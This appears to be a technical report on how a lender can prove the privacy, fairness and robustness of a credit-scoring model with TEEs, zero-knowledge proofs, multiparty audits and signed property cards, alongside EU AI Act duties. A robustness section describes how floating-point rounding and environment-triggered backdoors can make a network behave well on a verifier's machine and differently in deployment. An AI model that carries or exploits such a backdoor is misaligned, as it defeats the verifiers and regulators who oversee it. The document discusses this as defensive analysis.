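Rounding preserves privacy because of the post-processing rule. Let $M$ be a private training procedure and $g$ any later change that does not use the customers' data. For any set $S$ of possible final models, let $g^{-1}(S)$ be the models that $g$ turns into a member of $S$. Then

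$$\Pr[g(M(D))\in S] = \Pr[M(D)\in g^{-1}(S)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in g^{-1}(S)] + \delta$$

The last probability equals $\Pr[g(M(D'))\in S]$, so the changed model satisfies the same guarantee. If $g$ is random, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of its randomness.

Duddu and colleagues rely on this rule when they remark that combining differential privacy with other defences "does not consume additional privacy budget", but neither of their two arguments holds in general. The first is that any change to the data before training is part of the protected process. The second is that any defence applied after training uses no additional privacy budget.

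A defence applied after DP-SGD preserves the original privacy guarantee only if it doesn't use the private data again. Explaining a decision from the model's weights and the loan application meets this condition. But one defence in the study removes backdoors by fine-tuning the last layers on a tenth of the training data. If the lender did this with ordinary, non-private updates, the original guarantee would no longer cover the finished model.

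Changes to the data before training don't weaken a differential privacy guarantee if they treat each record separately, but many don't. A program that removes duplicates may keep or drop one person's record because of another's, so removing one person from the dataset could change several of the records used in training. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) cites an attack that exploited duplicate removal to increase the measured privacy loss of DP-SGD more than fivefold.

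Hu and colleagues also show how to calculate the extra privacy loss. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 loan files lack an income, and the lender fills in the average of the other 99,000. Replacing one person's file can change that average, and so all 1,000 filled-in values. The crudest analysis treats this as replacing about 1,000 people and multiplies $\varepsilon$ by about 1,000. But if incomes run from 0 to 1, each filled-in value moves by at most 1/99,000, and all of them together by at most about 0.01. Hu and colleagues' bounds depend on both how many records change and how far they move, so the increase in $\varepsilon$ can be small for a shift like this. Filling in a public average instead would avoid the increase.

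Szyller and Asokan trained a watermark without DP-SGD and ask whether the resulting model is still private. If the watermark images are unrelated to the customers, the extra updates depend only on the current weights and on public images. The post-processing rule should then apply here too, and the standard privacy guarantee should still hold for the customers. The watermark images have no protection. A proof of training would have to show that the steps without DP-SGD used no other data.

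Evidence about a model can also leak personal data. If the lender publishes a signed count of the women in its training data before and after adding Ms Jones, the difference reveals her sex, even if the hardware works correctly. A zero-knowledge proof of the same two counts would reveal just as much, because it hides everything except the statement it proves. Differential privacy in training doesn't cover these published counts. The lender can measure the gap on the regulator's data instead, or add noise to published counts and include them in its privacy accounting.

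### When the proof system changes the model

To use a zero-knowledge proof, the lender has to round its model's weights. The effect on accuracy depends on how coarse the rounding is. Wang found no measurable loss, but the 4-bit model in Schnabl and colleagues' audit did clearly worse than the original.

An accuracy score does not reveal what happened to a parity gap. Rounding can only change the decisions of applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off. If it reverses a share $d_a$ of the decisions in one group and $d_b$ in the other, the gap changes by at most

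$$d_a + d_b$$

If these shares are 0.2% and 0.5%, a gap of 0.046 could grow to 0.053 and exceed a threshold of 0.05, even though rounding changed fewer than 1% of decisions. The lender can count the reversals by running both versions on the test set, or measure the gap in the version it will deploy.

Rounding is a problem for robustness even without zero-knowledge proofs, because ordinary computers also round, while most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used this mismatch to construct adversarial images for robust networks trained on digits and photographs. It warns that an attacker could use the same mismatch to hide a network's fragile behaviour from a verifier.

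The order in which a chip adds numbers can also change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. If the chip subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1. A dishonest lender could build a network around such a sum so that it behaves well on the regulator's machine and differently on the lender's. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrated backdoors triggered by features of the deployment environment, and proved that a verifier can be sound for the theoretical network but not for the deployed one.

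The regulator should therefore ask which arithmetic a certificate covers, even if CROWN produced the certificate inside a TEE. A model that uses only whole numbers, with fixed rounding rules and no overflow, gives the same answer on any chip. Deploying the whole-number version used in the zero-knowledge proof therefore removes this source of error. PANDA still lacks a proof that its rounded certificate implies robustness.

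A proof of private training can restrict the lender much more. Bell and colleagues' efficient method requires a convex loss, so the lender may have to replace a neural network with logistic regression. This could make the model less accurate, but it also makes robustness easy to prove. With weights $w_i$, a constant $b$ and a cut-off at zero, a decision holds for every change of up to $r$ per feature if

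$$\Bigl|\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Bigr| > r\sum_i |w_i|$$

With weights 2 and −3 and $r = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.5. An application that scores 0.8 is safe because no permitted change can push its score below 0.3. The lender does not need to search for bounds, and a decision fails this test only if some permitted change can move its score to or past the cut-off.

Adversarial training of a logistic regression also has a convex loss, because the worst change to an input moves its score towards the wrong side by $r\sum_i|w_i|$. It might therefore be possible to prove private and adversarial training together. But the gradient of this loss jumps wherever a weight passes through zero, so a proof that relies on the gradient being small would probably need a smoothed version of the loss.

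Using a simpler model to prove privacy may rule out other defences, such as watermarking. Szyller and Asokan considered a private training method that uses a small classifier on fixed features, and concluded that the classifier lacks the capacity to store a watermark. A lender that switched to logistic regression to prove privacy would probably have the same problem.

### Proof that a defence ran and proof that it still works

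It is often easier to prove that the lender used a defence than to prove that the defence still works alongside the others. Duddu's thesis, *Deployment Concerns in Machine Learning Systems*, calls for both proofs. A TEE could sign a true statement that the lender trained its model adversarially, even if a watermark had cut robust accuracy from 82% to 65%, as happened in Szyller and Asokan's tests on photographs. The statement would also remain true if the lender then pruned the model, which reduced robust accuracy on faces to zero in Def\Con's tests.

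For robustness and fairness, the regulator should therefore ask for evidence about the final model. If that model meets the agreed threshold, the lender's choice of defences hardly matters. Differential privacy is different because it is a property of the training procedure. A proof that the lender correctly ran that procedure establishes the privacy guarantee, provided the proof also covers every later step that used customers' data.

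A watermark also needs a test on the final model, but showing the regulator the secret images would make the mark easier to remove. The lender could commit to the images before training and have a TEE report how many of their labels the finished model reproduces. This would reveal neither the images nor the weights.

Proving that two defences don't conflict is harder than proving that a model meets a threshold, because it also requires evidence about models with each defence alone. An outsider rarely needs that proof. On the pictures of clothing, the watermark lowered average robust accuracy from 69% to 51%. This is clearly a conflict, but the combined model would still pass a threshold of 50%, and even without the watermark the model would fail a threshold of 70%. The comparison is mainly useful to the lender, which has to find out why its model failed.

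If a test reveals a conflict, the lender has to change the order of its defences, choose other versions or train for both goals together, and then replace any evidence that the change invalidates. Before training, Def\Con can help the lender avoid some bad combinations, but a regulator shouldn't accept its prediction as evidence, because nobody has tested that prediction on the lender's model.

Testing one attack at a time can also miss the effect of attackers who work together. Aalto University's 2026 summary describes a framework for predicting when one attack makes another more effective, which the university's researchers tested on five new cases. For example, someone who can add records to the training data may be able to make membership inference easier. A low score in an ordinary privacy audit doesn't rule this out, but a valid differential privacy guarantee is stronger because it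 applies to every dataset, including one with planted records.

### Sharing the cost of several claims

Once the lender has a final model, it can often use the same work for several proofs. How much this saves depends on which parts of the work cost the most.

When two servers train a model on secret shares of the data, training accounts for almost all the data they exchange. In tests by Duddu and colleagues, training required hundreds of gigabytes or more of communication, while checking one proportion in the data required only about 0.01 GB. If the regulator also wanted to know the proportions of older applicants and first-time buyers, the extra checks would add almost nothing to the total.

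In protected hardware, a program can load the model and test set, hash them once and calculate several scores in one run, but each property still requires its own calculation. To measure a parity gap, the program runs the model once per applicant. To measure robust accuracy with a 20-step attack, it runs the model forwards and backwards about 20 times per applicant, which takes many times longer however quickly the files load.

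With zero-knowledge proofs, the lender can reuse one commitment to its weights across several proofs. At the slowest speeds Liang and colleagues measured for the smaller language models, three proofs would take about 6.4 minutes with a shared commitment, or 13 minutes with a new commitment for each proof.

Claims about the same decisions can share the proof of those decisions as well as the commitment. After proving the model's decisions on a test set, the lender can use them to calculate the parity gap, the ratio of approval rates and, if the outcomes are known, the error rates. These calculations only involve counting, which takes little computation compared with running the model inside the proof. Robustness claims can share less because every application needs its own certificate. But a certificate for changes of up to 2% also covers changes of up to 1%, so the lender should prove the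 larger size if it can.

A proof of private training shares little with the other proofs except the final weights. It has to cover the training data and the noise, which a parity gap proof doesn't include, so the lender pays the full cost of the privacy proof.

Sharing a commitment also requires compatible software. Only the participating regulator can check the commitments in Bell and colleagues' prototype, while anyone can check PANDA's. A lender that used both would need an additional proof that the two commitments contain the same weights. The systems must also round weights the same way. If one stores a weight of 0.3704 as 370 (scale 1,000) and another as 3,704 (scale 10,000), the two proofs are about slightly different models.

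Several claims can share a random sample of applicants as well, but their chances of error add up. If the lender makes three claims with 95% confidence each, the probability that all three are correct may be as low as 85%. To be 95% confident in all three together, it can make each with 98.3% confidence. For margins like those on the parity gap, this takes about 49% more applicants than a single claim at 95% confidence, but only about half as many as three separate samples at that level.

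## Choosing mechanisms and assembling the evidence for one model

A regulator that receives a signed parity gap, evidence of private training and a certificate for the loan files must check that all three concern the same model. Each signed statement includes hashes of its model and datasets, so the regulator can check this by comparing the model hashes.

### Property cards

Duddu and colleagues sort such statements into three kinds of short document, called property cards. A datasheet describes a dataset, a model card describes a model's training and test scores, and an inference card describes a single output. Every entry in a verifiable card has a signature.

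Suppose the lender refuses Ms Jones's application, which has the hash J. The regulator could receive these documents:

| Document | Signed statement |
|---|---|
| Certificate | A credit bureau supplied the repayment records in dataset K |
| Datasheet | 48% of the people in dataset K are women |
| Model card | Private training with $\varepsilon = 1$ on dataset K produced model H |
| Model card | Model H has a parity gap of 0.04 on test set T |
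| Certificate | The regulator drew test set T at random from recent applications |
| Inference card | Model H refused application J |

Because the hashes match, the regulator can conclude that the model used to refuse Ms Jones had a small gap on a suitable test set and came from private training on the bureau's records.

Suppose the lender rounds the weights of model H before deployment, which produces model G, and the inference card records that G refused application J. Every signature is still valid, but none of the other statements concerns G, so the regulator has no evidence about the fairness of this decision. A signed statement that rounding turned H into G would restore the link to private training, but the lender would still have to measure G's fairness gap. The missing link is easy to spot in Laminator because its verifier merges all statements about one hash into one card, so it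 would produce a full card for H and a nearly empty one for G.

### Who vouches for the code and the data

In Laminator's design, an endorser decides which measuring programs to trust and signs a certificate containing a program's hash and a template for the statements it may produce. For a fairness program, the template might fix the name of the metric and leave its value open, so the program can report any fairness gap but cannot report an accuracy. New certificates can accompany the evidence, so verifiers don't need new software for each new metric. The prototype is simpler and has a built-in list of trusted programs.

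The endorser should be the regulator or a testing laboratory it accepts, never the lender.

A program can count the women in a file, but it can't establish whether the people exist, where their records came from or whether the file suits the purpose. For these facts the regulator needs a certificate from an organisation that knows them, such as the credit bureau. The certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that signs it. The cryptography only prevents the lender from attaching the certificate to another file.

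### Public logs

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends the chain to every company that handles the data or the model. Each processing step runs in a TEE, and a client program hashes the step's inputs and outputs and signs a record of it. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning and earlier training to the original data.

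The records go into an append-only log built as a tree of hashes, so twenty hashes are enough to show that a log of a million entries contains a particular record. In preliminary tests on two language-model pipelines, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Atlas relies on the log's operator being honest, so the lender should not be the operator.

A log also helps prevent a lender from repeating a measurement until it likes the result. The lender cannot delete an entry, but it could run the program without logging the run. The regulator should therefore accept only runs that the lender announced in the log before they started, and count an announced run without a result as a failure.

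### Arc and later audits

A complaint may raise a question that nobody thought to ask when the decision was made. Arc, the system by Lycklama and colleagues, uses commitments to tie later audits to the original data, model and decision. The applicant keeps a receipt of about 720 bytes, regardless of the model's size. In an audit, several servers first check that everyone has supplied the original inputs, then compute the answer on secret shares.

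That check has to be fast, and ordinary hashes are slow to compute on secret shares. Arc instead treats a dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial. The numbers (3, 5, 2) become

$$g(B) = 3B + 5B^2 + 2B^3$$

The lender commits to this polynomial during training. At the audit, the servers pick a random point, say 2, and use their shares to calculate the polynomial's value there, 42. The lender must prove that the committed polynomial also equals 42 at that point. If the lender had changed the last number from 2 to 4, the servers would get 58 and the proof would fail. In practice the servers choose the point from a very large range, so two different datasets almost never give the same value. Adding a random number to both sides keeps the value from revealing information about the data.

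Lycklama and colleagues report that three servers took 123 minutes to train an image classifier with 431,000 parameters on secret shares. Arc's checks and commitments added 1.3 minutes, while a version based on ordinary hashes would have added 2.9 hours. These times are for servers that follow the protocol.

The audits can test a decision's robustness or fairness, or identify the training records that most influenced it. The robustness test adds random noise to the application many times and checks statistically whether the decision holds, so it provides a weaker guarantee than a certificate covering every permitted change. If an input does not match its commitment, the servers can identify the party that supplied it.

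Arc has two drawbacks for the lender. If the lender trains its model in the ordinary way, it must still pay for a separate proof of training and a proof of each decision. It must also keep the exact training data for as long as audits are possible. If it deletes one customer's file at her request, the dataset no longer matches the commitment.

### The mechanisms compared

| | Query tests | TEE | Zero-knowledge proof | Multiparty computation |
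|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier trusts | Customers get the tested model | Chip maker, firmware, whoever guards the machine, measuring code | Cryptographic assumptions, equations | At least one server is honest; some schemes need a majority |
| Who must be online | Both sides during the test | Nobody after signing | Usually nobody; both sides for some proofs of private training | All servers throughout |
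| Prover's cost | Ordinary predictions | Usually under 15% more than the same job in a TEE | Seconds to months | Minutes to days, often hundreds of gigabytes of traffic |
| Verifier's cost | Collecting a sample and sending it | A few signature and hash checks | Milliseconds to minutes | Low, unless it runs a server |
| Properties | Parity gap, accuracy, attack scores; can refute a privacy claim | Anything a program can compute | Those with a purpose-built proof | Anything a program can compute, but slowly |
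| Largest model shown | Any model that answers queries | 8 billion parameters | 13 billion for a test score (estimated), 11 million for private training, 2.9 million for robustness | 85 million (estimated) |

The figure of 85 million comes from Arc's tests on a BERT language model. One pass over 2,500 examples would take 5.4 days. Attestable has announced proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would raise the figure for zero-knowledge proofs if the company published its method.

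A prover should choose the mechanism for its training claim first, because it has the fewest options for that claim. If the prover needs a TEE for training anyway, it can measure the finished model on the same machine at little extra cost, using the same hashes.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies the assessment of a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for such uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A private lender's model that is already in use on 2 December 2027 is subject to these duties only if its design later changes significantly.

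From then on, the lender will have these main duties concerning evidence:

- **Accuracy:** The system must reach an "appropriate" level, and the instructions for use must state that level and the metrics.
- **Robustness:** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. As the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out, the provider must also take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.
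- **Data quality:** Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- **Documentation:** The European Commission's text of Annex IV asks for the metrics, information about the test data, test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and does not require adversarial training or differential privacy. The lender also assesses its own compliance, because among stand-alone systems only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body. Authorities can still examine the documentation, so the lender needs evidence that can withstand their checks.

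The Act does not require that evidence to be cryptographic. The technical standards that should explain how to comply are late, which was one reason for the postponement. Whether hardware reports or zero-knowledge proofs will satisfy them is uncertain, so the lender should attach these to its signed test reports and not expect them to replace those reports.

The new Article 4a makes property attestation more attractive. It lets a provider use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but only under strict conditions, one of which is that no other party receives or accesses the data. With property attestation, a lender can prove its parity gap to an outside auditor without sharing the records. The lender's lawyers would need to decide whether running the measurement on a rented machine counts as giving another party access, even if the TEE keeps the data encrypted.

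### The lender's case

Suppose the lender has 200,000 loan files and wants a neural network with about 300,000 parameters. The lender plans 20 passes of DP training, with a ten-step search for altered applications and a penalty for unequal approval rates. The regulator accepts hardware evidence from a machine that a cloud company guards.

| Claim | First choice | Runner-up | Computing time for first choice |
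|---|---|---|---|
| The loan files are genuine | Certificate from the credit bureau | Inspection by an auditor | – |
| Training satisfied $\varepsilon = 1$ in total | Whole training run in a TEE | Zero-knowledge proof of DP-SGD | Up to 2 hours |
| The parity gap is at most 0.05 | TEE measurement on 38,400 applications | Zero-knowledge proof of the same decisions | Under 1 minute |
| An agreed share of decisions is robust | CROWN in a TEE on 1,000 applications | PANDA | About 10 minutes |
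| The tested model makes the live decisions | Signed inference cards | OATH's audit of a random sample | 7 ms per decision |

**Privacy.** The training estimate is based on a network with 308,482 parameters that Duddu and colleagues trained on census records in SGX. Five passes over about 24,000 records took under 2 seconds, not counting data preparation. At that speed, the lender's 20 passes would take about a minute. Searching for altered applications makes training take roughly 11 times as long. If clipping each record's gradient separately slows training another tenfold, the total is still under 2 hours.

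The runner-up is much slower. Scaling up VeriDP's time for a smaller network gives about 14 hours per pass without the search. The proof would have to cover the search too, because otherwise the lender could let Ms Jones's file influence the altered versions of other people's applications. With the search included, 20 passes would take about four months on one processor core.

The fairness penalty should use public data, to use less of the privacy budget. The lender should train for all three goals in one run, because a second run on the same files would increase $\varepsilon$.

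**Fairness.** With 19,200 applications from each group, the margin of error is at most 0.01, so the measured gap must be no more than 0.04. The TEE is the better choice mainly because the lender already uses one for training. A zero-knowledge proof would be almost as good, since *FairZK*'s baseline proved a similar number of decisions in under a minute.

**Robustness.** CROWN can bound the scores of 1,000 applications in minutes, while PANDA would probably need 6 to 12 hours on one core. The program should count a decision as robust only if its margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error. The lender could also include the model's score against a strong attack at little cost.

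**Live decisions.** Attestation added 6.6 milliseconds to each of the census network's predictions when it used a signing key that the enclave created at the start, a delay no applicant would notice.

The order of work matters because some mistakes are impossible to repair later:

1. The lender and the regulator agree on the metrics, thresholds, groups and permitted changes. An independent reviewer approves the training and measuring programs.
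2. The bureau certifies the loan files, and the lender commits to them.
3. The lender tunes its settings on public data and checks there whether the three defences work together.
4. It announces the training run in the log, then trains once in the TEE.
5. It rounds the weights if it wants to, with a signed statement linking the old hash to the new one, and commits to the final model and cut-off.
6. Only then does the regulator draw the test applications. The TEE measures the gap, the accuracy and the robustness of the final model.
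7. The lender deploys that model, and every decision comes with an inference card. The evidence expires on an agreed date or when the model changes.

If the model fails in step 6, retraining it on the same files would use more of the privacy budget. A lender that promises $\varepsilon = 1$ in total could therefore plan for two runs with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each. This makes the first model less accurate but lets the lender try again without breaking its promise. The regulator must draw new test applications for the second attempt.

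The computation fits into an afternoon. Reviewing the code and collecting 38,400 representative applications will probably take much longer.

### If the regulator distrusts chip makers

Without a TEE, the privacy claim is the main obstacle. The most practical solution is to replace the network with a logistic regression and use Bell and colleagues' method, which would take roughly 35 minutes on the lender's files if each has 50 features.

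The simpler model makes the other claims easier to prove. For robustness, the lender needs only one inequality per application, which it can prove in zero knowledge. It can skip adversarial training if enough decisions satisfy the inequality without it. To correct the fairness gap, the lender can choose a single cut-off using public data. It can then prove the size of the gap in zero knowledge, and OATH can audit the live decisions.

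The lender should first check how much accuracy it loses. If the loss is too great, it could keep the network and train it on secret shares held by independent companies. Judging by Arc's times, the search for altered applications would probably make this training take several days or more. Otherwise, the lender can prove the network's fairness and robustness in zero knowledge and drop the privacy claim.

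### If the model is a large language model

If the lender instead fine-tunes a language model with 8 billion parameters to read applications, protected hardware is the only realistic option for the privacy claim, preferably with a protected GPU. The claim would cover only the fine-tuning, not the original developer's training.

The robustness claim has to change too. The model is far larger than any in PANDA's tests, and "one percent of each feature's range" has no obvious meaning for text. The lender could agree on a set of rewordings with the regulator and report how often they change the decision. The result is a measured score and is weak evidence about other rewordings.

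The parity gap needs no new definition, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) can measure it with modest overhead. Query tests become a stronger second choice because their cost to the verifier barely depends on the model's size. If the regulator also distrusts chip makers, it can get a zero-knowledge proof of a test score on a limited number of texts, but it cannot get a practical proof that the fine-tuning was private.

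### The verifier's checks

The verifier in Atlas (Spoczynski et al.) first checks that the expected parties signed the statements and that the hashes match the expected files. It then checks the hardware evidence for each processing step, and finally follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. The regulator can use the same order. Atlas stores the results of earlier checks, so a small change to the model doesn't mean checking everything again.

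Valid signatures can still accompany useless evidence. These are the common failures:

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched hash | The inference card and the fairness statement name different models | Ask for a signed link between them and a new measurement |
| Unknown measuring code | The program's hash has no endorsement, or an endorsement for another property | Reject the result until a reviewer approves the program |
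| Test set chosen by the prover | The test set has no certificate from the regulator, or it existed before the lender committed to the model | Draw a new sample and repeat the test |
| Stale report | The report has expired, or its firmware has since lost approval | Repeat the measurement on approved firmware |

A report can be out of date even if its hashes match. For example, if the lender starts serving a new region with the same model, last year's test set no longer represents its applicants.

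The regulator should also compare the documents with the list of claims from step 1, because a lender that fails one test can leave out the result and every remaining signature will still be valid.
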